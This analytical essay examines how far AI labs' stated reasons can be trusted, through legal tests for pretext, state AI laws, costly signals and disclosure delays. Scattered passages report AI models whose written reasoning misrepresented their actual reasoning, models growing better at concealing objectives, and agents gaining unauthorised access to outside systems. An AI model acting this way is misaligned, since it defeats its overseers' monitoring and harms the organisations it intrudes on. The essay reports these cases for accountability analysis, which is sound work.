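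The row on reasoning shows a wider gap. In August, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described what the company's training was meant to do (Fortune, 2026), while Mills's sources described what some models had done. Both accounts can be right, but a reader who relied on the public statement would have known what OpenAI intended but not what happened. The monitors that OpenAI describes also work less well if a model's written reasoning misrepresents its actual reasoning.

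The row on money compares a promise with a prediction, so nobody can check it yet. Anthropic cited one case in which it delayed a model's early training to improve security. OpenAI replied to Mills that its new safety requirements could slow its releases.

Two dozen sources are a lot for an anonymous story, and they agree on much, but they can't show what share of several thousand employees think the same. The claims are also about beliefs, and mostly about models that the companies haven't released. They don't show that executives overruled a safety objection to release a particular model. Evidence of that could come from records of the objections staff raised during release reviews and what happened to each.

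The sources for this story seem unlikely to have been promoting Anthropic, because some of them accused their own executives of being out of touch and wanted training to stop. A promotional motive is still possible, since Anthropic had recently sold shares to the public and calling a company's next product "too powerful to release" makes it sound impressive to investors.

### Records that would decide between the explanations

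Critics suspect a lab of hiding commercial motives behind safety talk when it releases a model and calls it safe, and of advertising when it holds a model back and calls it dangerous. Either suspicion may be right in a given case. But someone who would have suspected Anthropic whatever it did with Mythos can't treat its decision as evidence for the suspicion.

How much outsiders can learn from a lab's decision to hold back a model depends on what the lab expected to gain from it. Suppose a careful lab would hold back a risky model 60% of the time, and a lab that cares only about money would do so 20% of the time. Seeing a lab hold one back then triples the odds that it is careful. But if the publicity from a dramatic warning is valuable enough that the second lab would also hold back 60% of the time, the decision doesn't help outsiders tell which kind of lab it is.

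The suspicion that safety is a cover for commerce also assumes that releasing the model is profitable, whereas the suspicion that safety is mere promotion assumes that holding it back is. A forecast the lab made before the decision would show which option it expected to be profitable. The table lists other records that would help.

| Decision | Would support the safety reason | Would support a rival explanation |
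|---|---|---|
| Launching GPT-4o in May 2024 | Leaders told testers before the tests that they could move the date | A message tied the date to Google's conference |
| Restricting Mythos | Staff chose partners for the software they protect, and set security conditions for a wider release | A capacity forecast showed that Anthropic couldn't serve the public, or a publicity plan came before the security assessment |
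| Dropping the promise to pause | Anthropic drafted the change when none of its models was close to requiring a pause | Staff had warned that the next model would require one |
| Pausing OpenAI's training | The chips stood idle or ran safety tests | OpenAI moved the chips to paying customers |
| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra | The model missed pass marks that OpenAI had set before the tests | Customers in early trials disliked it, or OpenAI released its successor with similar scores |

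Some of these records could support both explanations. A capacity forecast might show that Anthropic couldn't have served the public in April, while its security assessment showed that it wouldn't have wanted to even with enough capacity. Either reason would then have been enough for the restriction, so Anthropic's stated reason would be true but not decisive.

OpenAI may soon produce better records of this kind. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published the day it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, proposed that developers be required to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI called full safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation, "an aspirational north star". The documentation would be most useful to outsiders if OpenAI kept every dated draft, including any in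 which a reviewer advised against continuing. It will be another after-the-fact justification if staff write it once leaders have already decided.

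## When a misleading reason breaks the law

Preparing a justification after the decision is usually legal. No general American law requires companies to give their true reasons, or any reasons at all. Separate laws protect investors, customers and employees from particular kinds of deception, and since January 2026 California has had a law covering deception about catastrophic risk from AI. Whether a misleading reason breaks any of these laws depends largely on who received it and what they stood to lose.

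### The bank directors' reasons

The leading case on stated reasons began in 1986, when First American Bankshares set out to buy out about 2,000 minority shareholders through a merger. They owned 15% of a Virginia bank that it controlled. The bank's directors asked the shareholders to vote for the merger and wrote that the board had approved it because $42 a share was a "high" value. Sandberg, one of the shareholders, claimed that the directors had really supported it to keep their seats on the board. A jury decided that her shares were worth $60 each and awarded her the difference of $18 a share.

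In *Virginia Bankshares v. Sandberg* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court held that shareholders can sue over a knowingly false statement of directors' reasons. Justice Souter wrote that such a statement makes two factual claims, one about why the directors acted and one about the subject of the reason, which in this case was whether $42 a share was a high price. He rejected the argument that reasons are too hazy to litigate, writing that they are usually "matters of corporate record" that minutes and other documents can support or refute.

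But a shareholder who proves a hidden motive must also show that the statement misled people about its subject. Sandberg had evidence that the bank's real estate had gained value, that the buyer dominated the thin market for the bank's shares, and that the business was worth more than $60 a share. Souter wrote that without such evidence the Court would have ruled against her on this point. He thought that allowing suits based only on directors' motives would encourage people to sue in the hope of a settlement.

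Suppose the messaging company asks its shareholders for a vote and tells them it closed the contact lists because outside apps were leaking them. If the executives knew that no app was leaking anything, the shareholders may have a case. If the apps were leaking but the executives cared only about hurting the rival, the shareholders would probably lose, even though privacy wasn't the real reason.

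The bank's directors also argued that they had disclosed enough for readers to judge. They had disclosed that they would keep their seats after the merger, but not that they expected to lose them if they opposed it, an expectation at least one director admitted in testimony. Souter called this sort of disclosure a half-truth. Accurate facts elsewhere in a document make up for a misleading reason only if an ordinary shareholder would notice the contradiction.

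Sandberg lost in the end because the Court held that the false statement hadn't caused the minority shareholders' loss. The buyer already held 85% of the shares and didn't need their votes.

### Beliefs and vague praise

Companies often present a reason as a belief. Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, told people buying its shares that it believed its contracts with drug makers were legal. The federal government later accused it of taking kickbacks, and pension funds sued under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, which covers the registration statement a company files before selling shares to the public. Buyers can sue if the statement misstates a material fact or omits one needed to keep it from being misleading, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's summary of the question in *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers Dist. Council* (2014).

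In 2015 the Supreme Court held that an honest opinion isn't an untrue statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council* (2015) explains that a company can still be liable if it didn't hold the opinion, or if it omitted facts about its inquiry or knowledge that conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume. Cleary Gottlieb's *In Omnicare, Supreme Court Clarifies the Scope of Liability* (2015) adds that a company can also be liable if the opinion includes supporting facts that are untrue. The Court's example of a misleading omission was a company that calls its conduct lawful without disclosing that it never asked a lawyer, or that its lawyers advised otherwise. A company wouldn't have to disclose that one junior lawyer disagreed with six senior ones.

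Law firms summarised the ruling to suit their clients. Robbins Geller, which represents investors, stressed in *The Supreme Court rules on securities issuers' liability* that investors need not prove the company disbelieved its own statement. White & Case quoted the Court's warning that identifying the omitted facts is "no small task". The task is harder because the facts are usually in the company's files, and federal law generally halts discovery in securities suits until a judge has accepted the complaint. Investors therefore often need a leak or a whistleblower before they can get the documents.

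Courts also dismiss claims over vague praise, known as puffery, reasoning that no reasonable investor relies on it. In 2017 the Ninth Circuit rejected a suit over Hewlett-Packard's ethics code, which its chief executive had broken, because such codes are aspirational. The same court revived the Google+ shareholders' claims about quarterly reports, but not those about Google's general commitment to privacy. A statement like "We take safety seriously" therefore carries little legal risk for a lab. But even a short or general word can be specific enough to support a claim, as "high" was in Sandberg's case, because appraisers can check a price.

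### What companies tell their customers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers. Under its 1983 policy, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead people acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive. State laws are broadly similar, and New Mexico used its own law to win the verdict against Meta.

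A company's motives rarely affect what its customers choose, so a false public rationale is often not material, which makes it hard to challenge as deceptive. The FTC could more easily challenge a false claim that the messaging company's contact lists are closed than a false claim that they were closed for privacy. The FTC also expects a company to have evidence for a factual claim before making it, so a consultants' report written afterwards doesn't make up for missing evidence.

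A company's defence of its own conduct may not count as advertising. In the 1990s Nike answered criticism of its suppliers' factories with press releases and letters to universities. Marc Kasky, a Californian, sued under the state's false-advertising law, and Nike argued that the First Amendment protected its statements as part of a public debate. In 2002 the California Supreme Court ruled 4–3 for Kasky, holding that the statements were commercial speech because Nike had aimed them at buyers and described its own business. The U.S. Supreme Court took the case but dismissed it without deciding the question, and Nike settled for $1.5 million. An AI lab's blog post about holding back a model is similarly hard to classify, because the lab may be trying to win customers and influence legislators at once.

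### False reasons for dismissing someone

Employment law has the most developed test for pretext, which comes from *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973). McDonnell Douglas, an aircraft maker, laid off Percy Green, a Black mechanic, who later took part in a protest that blocked roads to its plant. When he reapplied, the company rejected him and cited the protest. The Supreme Court set out how to decide whether that was the real reason.

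1. The employee shows facts that suggest discrimination. Green was qualified, and after rejecting him the company went on looking for mechanics.
2. The employer gives a lawful reason. It needs some evidence but doesn't have to prove that this reason was the real one. In 1981 the Court added that the explanation must be "clear and reasonably specific".
3. The employee tries to prove that the reason is a pretext. The Court suggested that Green find out whether the company had kept or rehired white workers who had done comparable things.

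Green eventually lost, because the trial judge believed the company.

An employee can prove that an employer's stated reason was false and still lose. In *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993), a judge disbelieved the rule violations that a Missouri halfway house gave for dismissing a Black supervisor, but thought personal dislike might explain the dismissal. The Supreme Court held that disproving the stated reason didn't automatically entitle the supervisor to win. A judge or jury may infer discrimination from a false reason but doesn't have to, and giving a false reason isn't itself an offence in this area of law.

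In nearly every American state, an employer can dismiss someone for any reason that no law or contract forbids. A researcher who proves that an AI lab lied about why it dismissed them, and that the real reason was their criticism of its safety practices, still needs a law that protects that criticism.

### Whistleblowers at AI labs

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer can't punish them for disclosing information if they have reasonable cause to believe it shows a breach of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.

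They may take the information to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them or a colleague with the power to investigate. The act doesn't list journalists or outside evaluators, so it doesn't clearly protect the kind of contact with METR that one researcher says OpenAI held against him when it dismissed him in October.

The burden of proof favours the employee much more than in *McDonnell Douglas*. The employee has to show only that the disclosure contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove overdetermination, by showing with clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. An employer couldn't prove this if its own files showed that the leak alone would have led only to a warning, as in Leopold Aschenbrenner's account of his dismissal.

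New York's new AI law has no whistleblower section, but the state's general labour law protects workers who report activity they reasonably believe is illegal or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

### The state AI laws

SB 53 also restricts what AI companies tell the public. A developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations may not make a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its frontier models", or about how it manages that risk. If its annual revenue is above $500 million, it also may not mislead people about whether it follows its published safety framework.

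The ban has an exception for a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". A company must meet both conditions, so the exception doesn't cover a careless claim it sincerely believed or a plausible claim it knew was false.

The act defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident would have to contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, and involve specified dangers such as help with weapons, autonomous cyberattacks or a model escaping its developer's control. A misleading reason for an update that makes a model flatter lonely users falls outside this definition, but exaggerating a catastrophic risk falls within it. For example, if a lab ran short of chips and invented a dangerous ability to explain a delay, it would be making a false statement about catastrophic risk. If the danger was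 real but the shortage was the deciding reason, it is much less clear that the lab would have broken the law.

SB 53 requires a large developer that materially changes its safety framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. But a company may have more than one framework. Anthropic wrote a "frontier compliance framework" to meet SB 53, alongside its older Responsible Scaling Policy. Nathan Calvin, in criticism that Mowshowitz reproduces, called the compliance framework weaker and objected that it has no binding provisions on using models inside the company. Amodei cited flexibility in defence, as he had for the dropped promise to pause. If the act covers only the compliance framework, Anthropic can drop a promise from the Responsible Scaling Policy with no legal duty to explain why.

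Only the state attorney general can seek penalties under these rules, up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes.

| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Ban on misleading statements; published frameworks; incident reports within 15 days; whistleblower protection |
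| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Published frameworks; incident reports within 72 hours; up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Annual independent audits of large developers from 2028 |

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 barred large developers from knowingly making false or materially misleading statements in or about the documents the act required. Later amendments brought most of the act closer to California's law.

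The law firm Morrison Foerster described the Illinois act in July 2026 as the first state law to require such audits. An auditor can check whether a company follows its framework before anybody sues, while the court tests apply only after a lawsuit begins. But a company can follow its framework and still give a misleading account of why it delayed a model, and an auditor has no obvious reason to check that account.

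Congress could override all three laws. According to Calvin's list, Anthropic had shared a draft bill that would have replaced significant parts of state law. Amodei agreed that the company could have handled the matter better.

### What changes when a lab sells shares

Fraud law already covers sales of shares in private companies, but investors generally have to prove that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly. Section 11 makes a company liable for a materially false registration statement even if the error was an honest mistake. Anthropic filed its statement on 26 October 2026. According to Anthropic (2026), the Securities and Exchange Commission declared it effective on 18 November. Two days later Anthropic closed the sale of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for a total of about $93.5 billion. A section 11 claim depends on whether the statement was accurate and complete on the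 day it took effect.

Once a company is listed, investors can also bring class actions over a misleading blog post if it distorted the share price, and federal law protects employees who report suspected shareholder fraud to a supervisor. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of people it affects. Under Delaware law, a shareholder needed 2% of the company to sue to enforce that duty before the listing, but now needs only $2 million of stock, or about 24,100 shares at the offering price. Voting gives outside shareholders less power, because a share held by the founders' company carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* notes Anthropic's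 warning that shareholders may find it hard to replace directors.

Any company selling shares to the public has to describe the risks to investors. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that Anthropic used 93 of its filing's 335 pages for this. In *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, Mills (2026) put the section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. The length is weak evidence of candour, since every warning also makes it harder for investors to complain later.

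Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests, and warned that capabilities may "advance more rapidly" than its safety measures. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, the company also wrote that its models increasingly do its safety research and have become better at concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result".

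In 2023 the Ninth Circuit let investors sue Facebook for saying that users' data could be misused when it already had been. Anthropic avoided this mistake at least once, writing that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented", as quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026).

Anthropic was vaguer about human extinction in the filing than its leaders had been elsewhere. Nolan reports that Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. According to The State of AI, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the odds above 10% within a decade. In the filing, Anthropic wrote that concerns "have been raised both within our organization" and by others that advanced AI could pose existential risks. Mowshowitz (2026),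 in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, objected to the passive voice and thought the company was playing down the danger.

The sentence is true, and Amodei's estimate was already public, so an investor would struggle to show that the sentence was misleading. The State of AI had predicted that a signed filing would make it riskier for Anthropic to talk about extinction. It probably did, and a careful lawyer can most easily reduce that risk by not saying who holds the worry.

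Chakravorti (2026) complained in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that the filing has little about risks to people other than investors. Securities law has the same bias toward investors, because it compensates people who lost money on shares. Someone harmed by a model that Anthropic misdescribed couldn't sue under section 11 unless they had bought shares.

### Which gaps the laws cover

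Silence is mostly lawful too. In 2024 the Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v. Moab* that investors can't sue under the main anti-fraud rule over an omission unless it turns a statement into a half-truth. Section 11 of the Securities Act is stricter, because it also covers the omission of facts that a registration statement had to include.

The table assumes that the company's statement was important enough to affect what its audience did. Vague and partial reasons mostly escape liability. The exception is disputes over dismissals, where the employer has to give the court a specific reason and the employee can look for other reasons for the dismissal.

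| Kind of gap | Investors | Customers | Dismissed employees | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False reason | Covered if it also misleads about the facts behind the decision | Covered if customers would have acted differently | Evidence of an unlawful motive, but not unlawful in itself | Covered if it misstates catastrophic risk or how the company manages it |
| Partial reason | A hidden motive alone escapes; a half-truth about the facts may not | Mostly escapes | Covered if the omitted reason was unlawful and decisive, or merely contributed in some whistleblower cases | Unclear |
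| Vague reason | Mostly escapes as puffery | Mostly escapes | Not enough once the case is in court | Mostly escapes |
| After-the-fact reason | Treated like a false reason | Later evidence doesn't excuse an unsupported claim | A changed explanation can be evidence of pretext | Covered if it misleads about catastrophic risk |
| No reason given | Escapes unless a rule requires disclosure | Mostly escapes | The employer must give one after the employee's initial showing | Large developers must justify material changes to their frameworks |

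## How far to rely on AI labs' explanations

Giving a misleading reason is usually legal, so outsiders usually have to decide for themselves how far to believe a lab. Some people give its explanations real weight, because staff, rivals and courts can expose false ones. Others discount them heavily, because commercial pressure is strong and exposure is slow. A third approach is to believe a lab more when its statements go against its own interests.

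### Relying on exposure

A lab that invents a reason depends on the silence of everyone who knows the real one. That silence is hard to count on, because many AI researchers chose safety work out of worry about the technology. Kokotajlo was prepared to lose his equity rather than promise never to criticise OpenAI. Rivals also have a motive to look for lies. Musk runs a competing AI business, and his lawsuit brought the private messages of OpenAI's founders into open court. Colleagues can catch a false statement, as Murati did when she checked what Altman had told her about a safety review.

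Amodei comes closest to holding this view. He wrote, in the October reply that Mowshowitz published, that something would be wrong if companies as large as Anthropic weren't "harshly criticized basically every day", and he defended the company's record as a whole. He has an obvious interest in being believed, though he conceded several of his critic's points.

The risk of exposure deters a lab from lying only if exposure would come soon enough. Suppose a false reason is worth $40 million to a lab and has a 30% chance of being exposed, which would cost the lab $200 million. The expected cost is $60 million, so a lab that weighs only the money would tell the truth. But if the lab discounts future money by 15% a year and exposure takes five years, the expected cost is worth only about $30 million today, less than the lab gains by lying. In this example, lying becomes profitable once exposure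 takes about three years.

### Discounting everything

An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argued that the best explanation for the end of OpenAI's Superalignment team seemed to be that the company was "no longer taking catastrophic AI risk seriously". Leike, who had led the team with Sutskever, wrote as he left that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". A few months later, Kokotajlo and a former colleague, William Saunders, wrote to the sponsor of a California bill on powerful AI models that OpenAI's complaints about the bill "do not seem in good faith", according to Fortune (2024).

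The commercial pressure has grown since then. OpenAI is preparing for a stock market listing that could value it at about $1 trillion, according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. If a reassuring explanation raised that valuation by 0.1%, the gain would be $1 billion, a thousand times California's maximum penalty for one misleading statement about catastrophic risk.

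These critics knew OpenAI from the inside, but they were mostly inferring executives' motives from their behavior. The Superalignment team broke up after Sutskever lost a fight over the chief executive, which could also have happened at a company that still took the risk seriously. Leike later joined Anthropic, a competitor.

Readers who discount everything AI labs say also lose information. OpenAI's admission that it kept GPT-4's details secret partly for competitive reasons is more informative than a slogan about taking safety seriously, but these readers would dismiss both. And disbelieving a lab's stated reason doesn't establish what the real one was.

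### Statements that cost the lab something

Courts give more weight to witnesses who testify against their own interest. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, has applied a related idea to AI. It defines costly signals as statements or actions that expose the sender to a loss if they back down or break their word, and describes four kinds.

- Tying hands means making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to abandon. Anthropic's promise to pause was one, but the company has since dropped it at no obvious cost beyond criticism.
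- Sunk costs come at the start, such as the price of building facilities to test models.
- Instalment costs come later and continue. The computing power that OpenAI now spends on monitoring its models seems to fit.
- Reducible costs also come at the start, but the sender can earn them back. A lab that spends money on making its models easier to interpret may end up with a better product.

Amodei relied on this kind of argument when he listed measures that had been costly to Anthropic. Besides the delay of Mythos, they included strong filters against biological misuse, a refusal to sell to companies based in China, a gift of 5% of the company's stock to a public benefit fund, and support for California's SB 53 when AI regulation was unpopular. In his view, these measures "far outweigh" the commercial decisions on Nathan Calvin's list. Readers can't check that comparison because nobody has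 put a dollar value on most of the items.

Whether a statement hurts a company also depends on the audience. Calling a model too dangerous to sell loses customers but may impress investors. In an analysis of Anthropic's call for the whole industry to slow down, Fudan University noted that outside observers had linked the call to the company's approaching stock market listing. That link is inferred from timing, but it shows why a statement that seems to go against a company's interests may not.

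*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) examines how hard it is to signal good intentions "successfully" without acting on them, and how the signal's meaning changes when people have an incentive to send it. If investors and regulators start to reward labs for admitting mistakes, more labs will admit them, though probably only small ones. An admission would then be weaker evidence of candour than it is now.

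Even so, this approach is the best starting point of the three, because it separates statements a dishonest lab would happily make from those it would rather avoid. Its main weakness is that it gives little help in judging flattering statements, which are sometimes true. A lab that delays a model purely for safety and says so will sound much like one that delays it for lack of chips but cites safety.

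### How AI labs differ from social media firms

Much of the best documentary evidence in this field comes from Meta and TikTok, and it may not apply to AI labs.

AI labs and social media firms share only some incentives. Social media firms gained from playing down harm, so a sceptical reader could assume the harm was worse than they said. An AI lab sometimes gains from playing it up. Safety is also more often good for sales at a lab whose business customers want an agent that reports honestly on its work. Instagram's staff, by contrast, expected private accounts to reduce its number of teenage users.

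Lab employees seem to be more outspoken than Meta's. Instagram's researchers criticised the decision on private accounts only in private messages, which surfaced through a lawsuit, whereas Leike published his complaints as he resigned. Silence from a lab's staff about a decision is therefore slightly better evidence that nothing was wrong than it would have been at Meta. That may change if OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, whatever the reason for it, makes others more cautious.

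Instagram could test a change and measure its effect on the time users spent on the app to a fraction of a percent. By contrast, a lab that calls an unreleased model dangerous is describing something that outsiders can't run and that its own staff only partly understand. Helen Toner, now at CSET, has argued that oversight must go beyond tests before release and cover the advanced systems that companies use internally, according to CSET's summary of her article.

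On the other hand, outsiders may soon know more about why a model misbehaved than about why executives released it, because AI agents leave transcripts. In May 2026 METR published a report on the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, using extensive non-public information that the companies supplied. The report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

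Evidence from social media firms applies best to AI labs when it shows how gaps between public and internal reasons arise. A growth team can prevail over five other teams at any company that depends on growth, and communications staff can write the public explanation for a decision they had no part in. The evidence is no guide to how often gaps arise at AI labs, because lawsuits can't establish the rate even for social media firms.

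### From decision to disclosure

The table shows how long it took for evidence of a company's internal reasoning, or of a decision it hadn't disclosed, to reach the public.

| Decision | Date | What came out, and when | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook announces limits on friends' data | April 2014 | Emails from a lawsuit, December 2018 | 4 years 7 months |
| Instagram keeps teenagers' accounts public by default | April 2020 | Quotations in a legal brief, November 2025 | 5 years 7 months |
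| TikTok announces its 60-minute limit | March 2023 | Passages in Kentucky's complaint, October 2024 | 1 year 7 months |
| OpenAI's founders discuss sharing less research | January 2016 | Their emails, March 2024 | 8 years 2 months |
| Altman signs papers that let OpenAI take back equity | April 2023 | The papers themselves, May 2024 | 1 year 1 month |
| OpenAI tests GPT-4o in a week | May 2024 | Anonymous accounts, July 2024 | 2 months |
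| OpenAI launches the update that flattered users | 25 April 2025 | OpenAI's own explanation, 2 May 2025 | 7 days |
| OpenAI's on-call staff let a hacking test continue | 27 June 2026 | OpenAI's own report, 26 August 2026 | 60 days |

The median delay is 55 months for the three social media decisions and about two months for the five at OpenAI. Much of the difference arises because a decision made in 2025 or 2026 can appear in the table only if the evidence came out quickly, so the shorter delay is less reassuring than it looks for people who rely on exposure. If the internal documents on OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra take as long to come out as Facebook's emails did, they will appear in April 2031.

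Quick disclosures also tend to be weaker evidence. Everything that came out within two months was either an anonymous account or OpenAI's own explanation, while the internal documents took at least a year to emerge. The explanation OpenAI published after seven days left out the finding about daily return visits, which took about seven months to reach the newspapers.

By the time outsiders see the documents that explain why a lab thought a model was safe, the lab may have released several newer generations, and few people may still be using that model.

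### Did companies keep their promises to the White House?

In 2023, fifteen companies agreed to eight voluntary commitments on AI at the White House's request, and Apple joined them in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses. It scores all sixteen companies using only material they had published by the end of 2024.

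The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 25 of the 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average score for this commitment as 17% in some places and 22.9% in another. The lower figure must be right, because the other five companies each got at most two of the three available points, so the average can't be above 20.8%.

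Two of the researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed on 75.6% of them, then settled the rest with their colleagues. If they had given out the same number of points at random, they would have agreed about half the time, so the scores involve a good deal of judgement. The researchers mostly blame the wording of the commitments. In one commitment, companies "commit generally" to protecting children, among other things, without defining what would count.

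Some scores are too generous. Four of the 30 points were for labelling AI-made images and audio or helping people identify them, and half the companies got all four even though they made no models of that kind. Without those four points, such a company with a score of 11 out of 30 (37%) would have 7 out of 26 (27%). Meta got the point for protecting children because it had partnerships with two child-protection organisations. The researchers gave credit for constructive steps even if a company also did things that undermined those steps.

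Other scores may be too harsh. Most of the commitments didn't require companies to publish anything, and a lab has good reasons not to describe how it guards its model weights. A zero can therefore mean either that a company did nothing or that it didn't disclose what it did.

An earlier check by *MIT Technology Review* relied on companies' answers to a journalist. According to Wang and colleagues, six of the first seven signatories replied. The magazine found more progress on testing and watermarking than on sharing information and reporting to the public.

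Neither study could have detected a company that published a good policy and ignored it. Wang and colleagues excluded leaks and press reports by design, which was fairer to the companies but ruled out the kind of evidence that revealed OpenAI had fallen short of its pledge of computing power. They also couldn't tell whether the companies had changed anything because of the commitments. For example, every company got the point for reporting what its models can do, but companies that sell models would report that even without a commitment.

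### What could replace trust in reasons

If outsiders could check what a lab did and what it knew, they would need to rely less on its explanations. Most available tools reveal what a lab did much better than why it did it.

| Tool | What it can reveal about motive | What it reveals about conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Preserved decision records | Which reasons the deciders discussed, and what would have changed their minds | Whether they followed the lab's procedure |
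| Commitments with measurable terms | Little, until keeping one becomes expensive | Whether the lab did what it promised |
| Outside evaluators with access | Little, unless they can question managers about the decision | What the models did, and which safeguards were running |
| Audits | At most, whether a justification existed before the decision | Whether the lab followed its own framework |
| Protected reporting | What a participant heard the deciders say | Dangers and breaches that the lab hasn't disclosed |

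OpenAI said in September that it was working on a framework to codify the safety documentation it had proposed for training runs. Such a document would explain why a run is safe enough to continue, but it wouldn't necessarily mention a launch date or a shortage of chips, which staff would discuss in other files. To show why a lab acted, the record would also have to include the commercial reasons, any objections, and the name of whoever made the final decision. The lab could give an outside auditor a sealed copy on the day of the decision so that nobody could rewrite it later. Staff who know that outsiders will eventually read the record may still leave out the awkward parts.

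Wang and colleagues recommend that companies specify the goal of each commitment and what evidence would prove they had met it. They also suggest that companies report progress after six months. OpenAI's computing pledge included a number but no agreed way to calculate it.

Keeping a measurable promise can become evidence of a lab's motives if the promise becomes more expensive to keep. Suppose a lab promises a tenth of its chips to safety research. In a quiet quarter, those chips could have earned $10 million elsewhere, so keeping the promise reveals little about the lab's priorities. If demand then surges and the same chips could earn $400 million, a lab that still keeps the promise probably cares a lot about the research, or at least about keeping its word.

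METR wants outside investigators to have much more access after serious incidents than it had at OpenAI. The Decoder reports that they would be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. For the most thorough investigations, METR also suggests removing parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. Because a full investigation could take weeks or months, it proposes narrower ones to establish the basic facts sooner. METR also wants to find the "motives" behind an incident, by which it means the models' motives rather than the executives'.

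Audits have a similar limit, since they can confirm that a lab ran a test but not that the result influenced its decision.

Protected whistleblowing can bring outsiders closer to a lab's actual reasons, because an employee may have been present when the decision was made. However, whistleblower laws protect reports of danger or lawbreaking, so they often don't cover an employee who reports only that the lab's public explanation was misleading.

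Preserved decision records would help most in disputes about a lab's motives, but outside evaluators probably matter more for safety, because a lab's reasons for releasing a model don't change how dangerous it is.

### Questions to ask about an announcement: OpenAI's Preparedness team

In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe. This reportedly happened at the end of July, days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI disputed the report. The questions below can be asked about most lab announcements.

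1. What changed, and does anyone dispute it? According to the *Financial Times*, senior staff in existing teams took over areas such as biological and cyber risk. On 18 August an OpenAI spokesperson said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and that research leaders for each area all reported to Saachi Jain. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) apologised for its earlier version and said the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team. In an update to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), the editors noted that the *Financial Times* had not withdrawn its report, and that nobody disputed the new division of responsibilities. Much of the argument is therefore about whether a team still exists once its subjects have separate leaders.

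2. How many independent sources are there? Probably one. Engadget, The Next Web and CTech all relied on the *Financial Times*. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident*, an AI-generated database entry, repeats the claim as fact, but it is a summary of news coverage and doesn't confirm anything.

3. What reason did the company give? OpenAI reportedly called the change "streamlining" ahead of its stock market listing. Brockman said the restructuring would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". One reason is about efficiency and the other about safety. Both can be true, but OpenAI hasn't said which was decisive.

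4. Could any evidence contradict it? Almost any reorganisation could count as streamlining, so that reason is vague. Brockman's is easier to test, because it would be wrong if the people responsible for risk had no say in how OpenAI develops its models.

5. Does the statement cost the company anything with its audience? Apparently not. Investors like a lean company, and critics want to hear that safety is part of development. An honest company might have said the same things, but so might a dishonest one.

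6. What else would explain the decision? OpenAI had already reorganised its safety staff. In July its chief research officer put the safety teams under a new vice-president of research and safety as the head of safety systems left, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*. Scandinaro now works on AI that improves itself, so OpenAI may simply have needed him elsewhere. Or its leaders may have cared less about catastrophic risk than before.

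7. Which record would separate these explanations? The proposal for the change would be a good start. If someone wrote it before 20 July, when OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion, the change can't have been a reaction to that discovery. The team's budget and staff numbers before and after would show whether OpenAI had cut the work or only moved it.

8. What should happen next if the stated reason is true? The people responsible for risk should still be able to stop a model.

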